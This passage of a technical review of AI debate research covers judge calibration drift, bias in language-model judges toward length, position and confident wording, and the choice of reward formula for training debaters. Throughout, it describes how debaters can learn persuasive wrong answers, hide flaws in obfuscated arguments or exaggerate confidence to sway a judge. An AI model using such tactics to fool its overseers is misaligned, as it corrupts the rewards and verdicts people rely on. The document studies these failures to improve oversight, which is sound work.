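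Both the correction method and the source of its labels affected how often correction made the Brier score worse than no correction. Platt scaling did so in 34% of these cases when fitted on another domain, but in only 12% when fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain. Temperature scaling, which adjusts one number instead of two, was safer in both settings, with rates of 13% and 9%.

Corrections fitted on another domain were riskier for better judges, which had less to correct. For four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best uncorrected Brier score, 0.232, and this kind of Platt scaling worsened it by 0.052 on average. The trend is tentative because there was only one strong judge and each domain had just 40 questions.

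### Why calibration depends on the debaters

A judge is calibrated only for a particular set of transcripts. Because the debaters write those transcripts, changing the debaters can change the judge's calibration even if the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to 500 of a proposer's solutions, and 450 of them are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated at this level. Then the proposer learns through training to write wrong solutions that look right. The judge now gives 0.90 to 450 correct solutions and 200 wrong ones, so only 69% of them are correct. It would still give each of the old solutions the same score.

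The judge can also become underconfident if the proposer gets better at the task. For example, the judge might give a probability of 0.90 to 900 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones. About 95% of those solutions would be correct, more than the 90% the judge predicted.

Assigned-answer debates limit this drift, because half of the answers are correct no matter how good the debaters become. But the debaters can still learn arguments that work equally well for right and wrong answers.

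Arnesen and colleagues saw signs of a shift when they used their trained judge on new consultants. These were versions of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than the GPT-4 models in the judge's training transcripts. At first the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time, although the consultant was right in half of the cases. The researchers suspected that the new consultant was less skilled or that its writing was unlike what the judge had seen. As they trained the consultant to persuade, the figure rose to 50%, matching the share of cases in which the consultant was right, but the judge's accuracy did not rise.

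An experimenter can't reliably detect such drift without knowing some of the true answers. Afrin and Shihab prove this by considering two collections of transcripts that look identical and receive identical scores, although 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any correction must give the same probability for both, so that probability will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

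Measuring and correcting a judge's calibration requires questions with known answers, but debate is supposed to work on questions without them. An experimenter could include some questions that people can check and measure calibration on those throughout training. Sixteen labels were enough to help in Afrin and Shihab's tests, although nobody was optimising answers against the judge. A correction fitted on the checkable questions might not work on the others.

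### Training an estimator against a prover

Researchers can also keep training the judge while the debaters train against it. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. A prover breaks a claim into simpler subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to break down further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. This continues until a subclaim is simple enough for a trusted checker, called the oracle, to decide.

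The protocol is a response to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw among many steps and the opponent can't find it. If the estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities, then in theory a dishonest prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw, even when the estimator can't find it.

Guan and Hou used QuALITY questions, with separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 were the oracle. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score on the subclaims from the latest debates. Every fifth round, reinforcement learning updated the prover, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers.

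The estimator's calibration did not improve steadily. Its Brier score varied somewhat less than in a comparison without training but kept fluctuating. Its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour changed little from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims were barely related to each other, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.50 at every level, although it could read the passage.

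The comparison without training also had a measurement problem. When the estimator failed to write a valid probability, the episode appeared with a Brier score of 0, the score of a perfect estimator, which made the untrained model look better than it was. Afrin and Shihab replaced unreadable answers with 0.50, which is safer. For one of their judges, up to 21% of answers were unreadable.

Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and that small models are not the whole explanation. Their experiment can't establish this, because weak models, shallow debates or a noisy oracle could have prevented learning, and they list all three among its limitations. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether calibration survives against a skilled opponent, because the prover never became skilled. They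 suggest training the estimator alone on a clean set of subclaims until its Brier score improves, and only then training a prover against it.

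## Testing whether style, length or confident wording moves the judge

A judge with good average calibration may still give an argument a higher probability when it is worded more confidently. An experimenter can test for this by changing only the wording and comparing the judge's probabilities before and after.

### The fixed-content test

The experimenter takes a transcript with a known answer, makes a copy that differs in one stylistic feature, such as length, tone, expressed certainty or the order of the speakers, and gives both versions to the same judge. The evidence, the reasoning and the true answer stay the same, so a judge that responds only to content should give the same probability for both versions.

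Suppose the judge gives debater A's answer a probability of 0.55 when A's speeches are plain and 0.85 when they sound more confident. The judge sides with A both times, so a reward based on the verdict is the same for both versions. If the reward is the probability minus one half, A gets 0.05 for the plain version and 0.35 for the confident one. Training would then favour the confident wording even if A's answer were wrong. A test that only counted changed verdicts would not detect this effect of wording on the reward.

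Rewards based on verdicts have the opposite weakness. If confident wording raises the judge's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, A goes from losing to winning, although the probability has risen by only 0.10. It is therefore worth recording both the verdict and the probability.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, define a measure for each. They compared seven ordinary language-model judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. For the probabilities, they use the mean shift

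Δ*p* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p̂*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the targeted answer on the original prompt and *p̂*ᵢ is its probability after the change. For scale, they also measure how far the probability moves when the judge gets the same prompt twice. Positive and negative shifts can cancel out in the mean, so an experimenter should look at the average size of the shifts as well.

Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is repeated, so this rate is subtracted from the rate of change after a rewrite. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after a rewrite and 5% when the prompt is repeated, the excess is 7 percentage points. The excess counts as a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points.

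The effect on accuracy also depends on which side gets the new style. If a judge dislikes padding, adding it to the wrong answer makes the judge more accurate, and accuracy falls only when the padding is on the right answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put padding and false citations on each side in turn. They also added a neutral note to some answers to see whether merely adding text would change the verdict.

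A judge that ignores the arguments would pass every test of this kind, so the experimenter also needs a change that should move the judge, such as breaking a step in the correct argument. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure to notice such a flaw as a judging error and uses "bias" only for reactions to irrelevant features. Its benchmark covers 12 such features, including an assertive tone, and measures bias only on pairs of answers that the judge got right before the change. A strong model first removes any rewrite that has altered which answer is better.

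### Position and length

While developing their debaters, Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they revised their arguments after criticism. But the revised arguments were also much longer, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether they were any better. They held a tournament on 291 questions between debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words. Debaters with higher word limits were more persuasive to the judge, GPT-4-Turbo.

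Khan and colleagues concluded that their judges favoured longer arguments even when these were of lower quality. Their comparison did not hold content fixed, and a 300-word argument has room for more evidence than a shorter one. In later debates, they asked for arguments of about 100 words and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

Newer judges differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges preferred padded answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). In other pairs, where the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o could tell useful length from filler.

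*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The study used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. An experimenter would have to test their own judge for length bias on debate transcripts.

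Position bias has also become smaller. Among the judges that Khan and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the most. Lukassen and colleagues found that ordinary language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, although all eight typed decision models did change theirs.

The order of the arguments still matters in hard cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had two advocate models argue opposite sides of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the results, depending on which of 20 judge-model set-ups was used. The figure was 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

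A likely reason for the difference is that these cases have no clear right answer, so a small change is enough to flip the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their changes mainly flipped verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about.

The judge with the 58% figure was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. It chose the first party 51% of the time, so on average it had almost no position bias. But a judge that flipped a coin would also choose each side half the time, and would change half its verdicts when the order was reversed. In the main experiment, this model had seemed the hardest to persuade, because its verdicts depended least on which advocate had written the arguments. Yet when it read only an argument against its initial verdict, it changed that verdict about 80% of the time. Suttle and Lillis think it could not identify the stronger of two competing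 arguments.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that debates in which speakers take turns favoured the second speaker. This advantage may come from the chance to reply as much as from the position in the transcript.

### Persuasive language

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language affects how judges score mathematics, where it should make no difference. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, and asked 14 judge models to score each solution from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive remarks to the same solutions without correcting the errors. The remarks used one of seven general techniques, such as flattery or claims of expert approval.

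The largest average increase on any benchmark was 8%, when GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for one set of wrong solutions rose from 3.88 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. Appeals to the judge's own consistency had the strongest effect.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o are mixed. The scores it gave rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by up to 6.5%. To compare the techniques' strength, the researchers averaged only the cases in which scores rose, which overstates the typical effect.

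The missed errors were a bigger problem than the persuasion. GPT-4o gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 3.3 even without any persuasive remarks. Some of these solutions may have deserved partial credit, but the wording should have less effect on a judge that finds the error.

The researchers also had Qwen2.5-14B judge pairs of solutions to 100 problems. They added persuasive remarks only to solution A and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. The most effective technique raised A's win rate from 36% to 42%. B's win rate hardly changed, falling from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, so most of A's gain came from pairs that the judge had considered equal. A reward based on probabilities might show similar shifts in pairs where the verdict did not change, but the experiment recorded only verdicts.

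Telling this judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible to persuasion, because it often repeated the persuasive remarks in its justification. All but one of the 14 judges, GPT-4.1-mini, were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3 or earlier, and the tests did not include an opponent who could point out the error.

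In a debate, persuasive prose can also distract the judge from the evidence. When Khan and colleagues had debaters present only quotations from the passage, GPT-4-Turbo judged much more accurately than when it read both quotations and arguments. The arguments had helped the debaters with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

Tone can have a much larger effect on typed decision models. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the worse one was only less clear, so the drop shows that tone can outweigh clarity, not that it can make a judge accept a false answer.

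The typed decision models had these biases despite good calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a judge assigns a 0.70 probability of being right to each of 500 plain arguments and 500 assertive ones. If 80% of the plain arguments and 60% of the assertive ones are right, the judge is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000. But its probability for the assertive arguments is 10 percentage points too high, so a debater can benefit by always sounding assertive.

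### Certainty and hedging

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of expressed certainty more directly. The researchers added phrases of certainty or doubt to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people checked that the results read naturally. Five judge models, given a reference answer to each question, then marked the answers as correct or incorrect.

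Doubtful wording had a much larger effect than confident wording. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were worded plainly and 91.2% when they sounded certain, but only 73.7% when they included a hedge. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with a hedge. GPT-4-Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Human judges assessed 100 answers and showed almost no sign of an effect, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

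Some of the hedges arguably changed the content of the answers as well as their style. One answer began with a statement that the model could not give a definitive answer, which a strict judge might reasonably treat as a refusal to commit. A test that holds content fixed has to use hedges that leave the claim intact.

In a second experiment, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response. Llama-3-8B was right 77% of the time when both were plain, and 47% when only the correct one included a hedge. When the correct response was hedged and the incorrect one sounded certain, accuracy was 52%, so the added certainty did not reduce it further. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller differences, at 93%, 88% and 90%. These judges seem to have penalised doubt without rewarding extra certainty. In a debate, that penalty alone puts an honest debater who admits a weakness at a disadvantage.

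Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, proposed a measure that takes the judge's confidence into account. One model explained the correct answer to a question neutrally, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a judge picked the answer it thought was correct. Their confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is

CW-POR = Σ (*w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ) / Σ *c*ᵢ,

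where *c*ᵢ is the judge's confidence in verdict *i*, and *w*ᵢ is 1 if the judge picked the false answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge gives one wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.9 and three right ones with a confidence of 0.6. It is wrong 25% of the time, but its weighted rate is 0.9 / 2.7, or 33%. A weighted rate above the ordinary error rate means that the judge is more confident when it is wrong.

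The experiment used five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with the same model in all three roles. Most had their lowest weighted rate when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may have left out the details needed to recognise the truth, while long ones gave the false side more room for rhetoric.

The weighted rate cannot show how much of the error was due to style, because the true and false answers also differed in content. The experimenters could have separated the two effects by having models argue for each answer both neutrally and forcefully. The rate also leaves out harmful shifts in confidence that don't change the verdict. If forceful wording lowers the judge's probability for the right answer from 0.85 to 0.55, the verdict is still right, so the shift does not count as an override. But a debater rewarded with that probability would lose about a third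 of its reward.

### When confidence is evidence

A judge can be right to respond to confidence, because a debater's certainty is evidence if debaters tend to sound more certain when they are right. Suppose 80% of correct arguments and 40% of incorrect ones sound assertive. A judge that gives a debater a 0.50 probability of being right should raise it to 0.67 after reading an assertive argument from that debater, because correct arguments are twice as likely to sound assertive.

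On subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already favoured. But arguments that went against a model's initial view received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons.

A model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its own words, can also help identify serious reasoning failures. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs in which one model constructed an answer and another audited it. Confidence identified these failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the constructor but only 0.634 for the auditor. The auditor's role is closer to a debate critic's, so a critic's confidence may be less useful for detecting poor reasoning.

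A judge that reads only the transcript can judge the debaters' internal confidence only by their words, which are a poor guide to it. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), models do not reliably use different phrases for different levels of confidence, and the level a phrase stands for changes with the task and its difficulty. The ranking of the phrases by confidence was somewhat more stable.

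*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models discuss causal questions and state their confidence. More confident arguments persuaded both models more easily, but the experiment could not show whether those arguments were better or the models were just reacting to the stated confidence.

A debater's stated confidence is useful to a judge when the debater is penalized for being confident and wrong. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward to train models to state their confidence. In the usual version of this reward, a model that states a confidence of *c* receives ln *c* if its answer is right and ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.60 gives an average reward of −0.67, while stating 0.90 gives −0.98. Exaggerating therefore lowers the model's average reward, but calculating the reward requires the true answers.

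A debater rewarded with the judge's probability loses nothing by exaggerating unless the opponent or the judge exposes the exaggeration. If confident wording raises the judge's probability, it also helps a debater who is defending a wrong answer. Once every debater sounds assertive, the judge can't use tone to tell who is right, and the increase from 0.50 to 0.67 is no longer justified.

### Claims a judge checks and claims it only repeats

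Confident claims help a wrong debater less if the judge checks them. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how badly a judge can do when it doesn't. A 120-billion-parameter model judged whether advertisements for crypto-assets met two principles of British financial regulation. Sarkar inserted short assertions, such as that the client could afford to lose everything, into advertisements that broke the rules. On one principle, the judge's accuracy fell from 74% on the ordinary advertisements to 27% on the altered ones. On the other, where a bare assertion was less convincing, accuracy was still 92%. The insertions changed the content as well as the style, but they added only unsupported claims.

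*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides the most direct evidence on whether judges check what a critic says. It tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and the judge could see the whole problem.

The experimenters scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. They also examined how often the judge worked through the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

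| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
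| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gains came only where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges tended to summarise the objection as the critic's claim when they could have tested it.

Debate helped only when the critic knew something that the judge did not. It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since this was the case in all five pairings and two of them showed no gain.

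Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection rate for correct solutions about the same. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the proposer for a mistake. A critic could, for example, name an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could work through that case.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in these three pairings. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic, so the gain there did not come only from extra computation.

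The experimenters treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Each pairing had either both conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, or neither, so the results cannot show whether one would be enough. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. Their judges ended up within 3 points of their critics' accuracy, which could happen if they checked the critic's claims well or if they mostly adopted its conclusion. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they give little evidence of what the judges did when the critic was wrong.

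The study suggests a check before using debate to produce rewards. The experimenter takes a sample of problems with known answers, asks the judge to classify solutions without any debate, and asks the critic to classify the same solutions. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, debate is unlikely to help. The experimenter then reads some of the judge's responses to debates to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or repeats them.

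The same check could include a fixed-content test, in which the experimenter rewords some of the critic's objections to sound more assertive and others to sound more hesitant. The experimenter would also replace some valid objections with false ones. A judge that checks claims should change its probability much more when an objection becomes false than when its tone changes. The study did not include this test, so it does not show whether the judges that checked more were also less swayed by style.

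## Turning the judge's probability into a reward

The usual formulas for converting the judge's probability into a reward all give a debater a higher reward when the judge is more confident in that debater's answer. They differ in how much the reward changes for a given change in confidence, and therefore in which debates influence training most.

### The formulas compared

Let *p* be the judge's probability that debater A's answer is correct, and 1 − *p* its probability for B's answer.

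| Reward | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 1 if *p* > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 if *p* < 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Probability | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Log probability | ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) |
| Difference in logits | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) |
| Vote share | *r* | 1 − *r* |

The difference in logits is the judge's logit for A's token minus its logit for B's. The vote share *r* is the fraction of judge samples that favour A. The two players' vote shares add up to 1, not 0, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect the game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own.

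Here is what A gains under each formula from three changes in the judge's confidence.

| Change in confidence | Win or loss | Probability | Log probability | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.61 | 1.69 |

Only comparisons within a column mean anything, because an experimenter can multiply any reward by a constant.

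With a win-or-loss reward, a debater gains only by moving the judge's probability for its answer above 0.50. A debater that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.10 has made a much better case, but its reward doesn't change.

Using the plain probability as the reward gives every percentage point equal weight, so the change from 0.60 to 0.80 is worth the most. This directs training towards debates in which an argument can still move the judge a long way, because a debater who already has the judge at 0.90 can gain at most another 0.10.

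When the reward is the log probability, it depends on the proportional increase in the judge's probability. Raising that probability from 0.02 to 0.10 multiplies it by five, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 multiplies it by only 1.09. Debaters therefore gain most by defending answers that the judge has almost rejected. If the judge is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, most of those answers are wrong.

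The log reward also changes by different amounts for the two debaters when the judge's probability shifts. If B's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, B's reward rises by 1.61, while A's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and A's reward falls by only 0.09. Both debaters have a reason to avoid risk, because an even chance of ending at 0.90 or 0.10 gives an average reward of −1.20, compared with −0.69 for a certain 0.50.

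*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this kind of curve for ordinary reward models, which score single outputs without a debate. According to the paper, the usual scores treat each improvement the same, however good the output already is. Taking the log of the sigmoid (the function σ used earlier for recalibration) gives diminishing returns instead. Since *p* is the sigmoid of the difference in logits, ln *p* has the same form.

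### Why logits reward making a sure judge surer

The difference in logits is the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Going from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the odds from 9 to 49, and going from 0.02 to 0.10 raises them from 1/49 to 1/9. Both changes multiply the odds by 5.4, so they earn the same reward.

When the judge is nearly certain, a small rise in its probability can multiply the odds many times over. A debater that moves the judge from 0.98 to 0.998 gets a reward of 2.32, while one that moves an undecided judge from 0.50 to 0.80 gets 1.39. In 2023, Anthropic used this reward to train versions of Claude 2 to debate.

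Model judges are often overconfident at the ends of the scale, which weakens the case for rewarding the last two percentage points so heavily. If their probabilities were reliable, going from 0.98 to 0.998 would mean a tenth as many errors. But when Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict and was still over 98% confident. Under a logit reward, such a reversal changes a debater's reward from at least +3.9 to at most −3.9.

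Using logits as the reward also encourages a debater that is ahead to gamble. An even chance of ending at 0.82 or 0.98 gives an average reward of 2.70, while a certain 0.90 gives 2.20. If the reward is the plain probability, both give an average reward of 0.90.

Both logarithmic rewards are unbounded, so a few extreme verdicts can dominate a batch of training examples. They also don't work with raw vote shares, because a debater that gets none of the eight votes has a log reward of minus infinity. The experimenter has to set a minimum share first.

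*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives a reason to prefer a bounded reward. Its method subtracts a reference score from a reward model's score and applies the sigmoid function, which is steepest at zero and levels off towards 1. This makes reinforcement learning more stable. A judge's probability is already the sigmoid of its logit, so rewarding debaters with the logit instead removes this safeguard.

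### Preference training with graded targets

Arnesen and colleagues tested several of these rewards in preference training. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. Ordinary DPO doesn't account for how much better it is, so a speech that raises the judge's confidence by 0.01 more than its rival counts the same as one that raises it by 0.50 more. They changed the method to use the size of the difference.

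Branching rollouts produce comparable speeches. In each two-turn debate, one debater is the target and writes two versions of its opening speech. The opponent writes one opening, which goes into both versions of the debate. The target then writes two alternative second speeches in each version, and the judge scores the four resulting transcripts.

A speech's reward is the judge's expected confidence in the target's answer at the end of the debate. Each second speech appears in only one transcript, so its reward is the judge's confidence after that transcript. Each opening appears in two, so its reward is the average of the two final confidences. Averaging credits an opening for the replies it makes possible, although two samples give only a rough estimate.

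For two speeches with rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, the target preference is

σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)),

where γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. Suppose the first opening leads to final confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, and the second to 0.42 and 0.38. With γ = 7, the value they used for debate, the debate yields three training pairs.

| Pair | Rewards | Target preference |
|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.89 |
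| Second speeches after the first opening | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Second speeches after the second opening | 0.42 and 0.38 | 0.57 |

The model being trained has its own implied preference between the speeches,

σ(β[ln(π(*y*₀) / π_ref(*y*₀)) − ln(π(*y*₁) / π_ref(*y*₁))]),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes speech *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is the same probability for a fixed reference model. The constant β, which they set to 0.5, controls how far the model may move from the reference. If the two models are identical at the start, this preference is 0.50. Training then moves it towards the target by minimising the cross-entropy between them, a penalty that is smallest when they match.

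For the pair with rewards of 0.80 and 0.60, the model reaches the target preference when its odds of writing the better speech rather than the worse one have risen by a factor of e^(7 × 0.20 / 0.5), or about 16. For rewards of 0.42 and 0.38, the factor is 1.75. These figures leave out a small extra term that raises the probability of the better speech. In ordinary DPO the target is always 1, so the model can keep reducing its penalty by raising these odds, even when the judge hardly preferred one speech to the other. The modified method approaches ordinary DPO as γ becomes very large.

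The rewards in the target preference can be plain probabilities, log probabilities or logits. With logits and γ = 1, the target is the chance that the first speech wins and the second loses, given that exactly one of them wins. The target is then 0.73 for confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, and 0.84 for confidences of 0.98 and 0.90. With plain probabilities and γ = 7, the targets for the same pairs are 0.80 and 0.64, so the choice of reward can change which pair has the stronger target preference.

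Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each reward. They adjusted γ for the three graded rewards to give the preferred speeches the same total weight across the training set, so the comparison tests the shape of the reward more than its scale. These are the win rates of the log and logit versions.

| Reward | Against the model before DPO | Against ordinary DPO | Against plain probability |
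|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Difference in logits | 76% | 71% | 42% |

Both versions clearly beat ordinary DPO, so the size of the judge's preferences contained useful information about how to persuade it. They did slightly worse than the plain probability, which became the reward for the main experiment.

The evidence for preferring the plain probability comes from only one judge and one small debater model. The tournament may also have favoured it slightly, because a debater won a match if the judge's average confidence in that debater was above 50% over two debates, and average confidence is what the plain probability rewards. More importantly, win rates measure persuasiveness, so they don't show which reward would lead to the most accurate verdicts. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in the main experiment, but that experiment did not compare rewards.

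### What each optimiser uses

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates. Arcadia Alignment calculates the chance of selecting a candidate directly from its rank. If a candidate ranks *k*th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, and the experimenter draws *n* candidates with replacement and keeps the best, the chance of selecting it is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top candidate has an 18% chance of being selected and the next one 15%, whether their scores are 0.91 and 0.90 or 0.99 and 0.10. Plain probabilities, log probabilities and logits all lead to the same selection because they rank the candidates in the same order. A win-or-loss reward does not, because every candidate above 0.50 ties.

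However, using logits instead of probabilities can change the ranking if the experimenter averages scores first. Arcadia Alignment averages the judge's probabilities for each solution across different critiques. Suppose one solution gets 0.60 after each of two critiques, and another gets 0.98 after one and 0.15 after the other. The first solution has the higher average probability (0.60 against 0.565), but the second has the higher average logit (1.08 against 0.41). Averaging logits would therefore favour a solution that scores very high after one critique and badly after another over one that scores moderately well after both.

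Ordinary DPO uses only the ranking of two speeches. Preference training uses the size of the difference between them only if its targets depend on that size, as they do in the modified method.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, always use the size of the differences between rewards. They make an output more likely when its reward is above the average for the model's outputs, and they do so more strongly the further above average it is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly can still train a model slowly if the rewards for the outputs it is likely to produce are close together. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the average variance of those rewards.

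Suppose two judges both rank answers perfectly. One gives right answers 0.60 and wrong answers 0.40, and the other gives 0.90 and 0.10. They are equally good for best-of-N. But if half of a model's answers are right, the variance of the reward is 0.01 with the first judge and 0.16 with the second, so the minimum training time is about 2.5 times as long with the first.

Razin and colleagues also tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using one reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They made a version of that reward model that ranked every output the same way but squeezed the scores together. The language model improved more slowly with this version than with reward models that ranked at most 66% of pairs of its own outputs correctly. The less accurate reward models' advantage was temporary. With enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could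 fall. The experiment used ordinary chatbot prompts, not debates.

Multiplying all of a judge's scores by a constant greater than 1 increases their variance, so the researchers put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Unlike multiplication, replacing probabilities with logits changes which debates matter most, because it gives more weight to those in which the judge is nearly certain.

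The choice of formula also determines how recalibration affects the rewards. Temperature scaling divides every logit by *T*, so under a logit reward it divides every reward by *T*. Under a plain-probability reward, it also changes the rewards' relative sizes. With *T* = 2, the gain in reward when the judge's original probability rises from 0.90 to 0.98 increases from 0.08 to 0.125, while the gain for a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

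### Why a scoring rule doesn't make debaters honest

The log reward resembles a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best average score when they state the probability they believe. Michael and colleagues used the same logarithm to score both the judges and the debaters in their human experiment, but it makes honesty the best strategy only for the judges.

A judge's score was

log₂(*p**) − 0.05*t*,

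where *p** is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The penalty gave judges a reason to stop when they expected to learn little from another round.

Suppose a judge believes that A is correct with probability *b* but reports *q*. Leaving out the penalty, the expected score is

*b* log₂ *q* + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *q*).

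This is highest when *b*/*q* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*), which happens only at *q* = *b*. The judge therefore does best by reporting its belief exactly.

A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends the debate with a probability of 0.80 for A, the scores without the penalty are as follows.

| Correct answer | Judge | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|---|
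| A | −0.32 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| B | −2.32 | −0.32 | −2.32 |

Unlike the judge's score, the debaters' scores don't depend on which answer is correct. Debater A scores higher whenever the judge's probability for A's answer rises, whether or not A believes that answer, so the scoring rule can't give A a reason to report its belief honestly.

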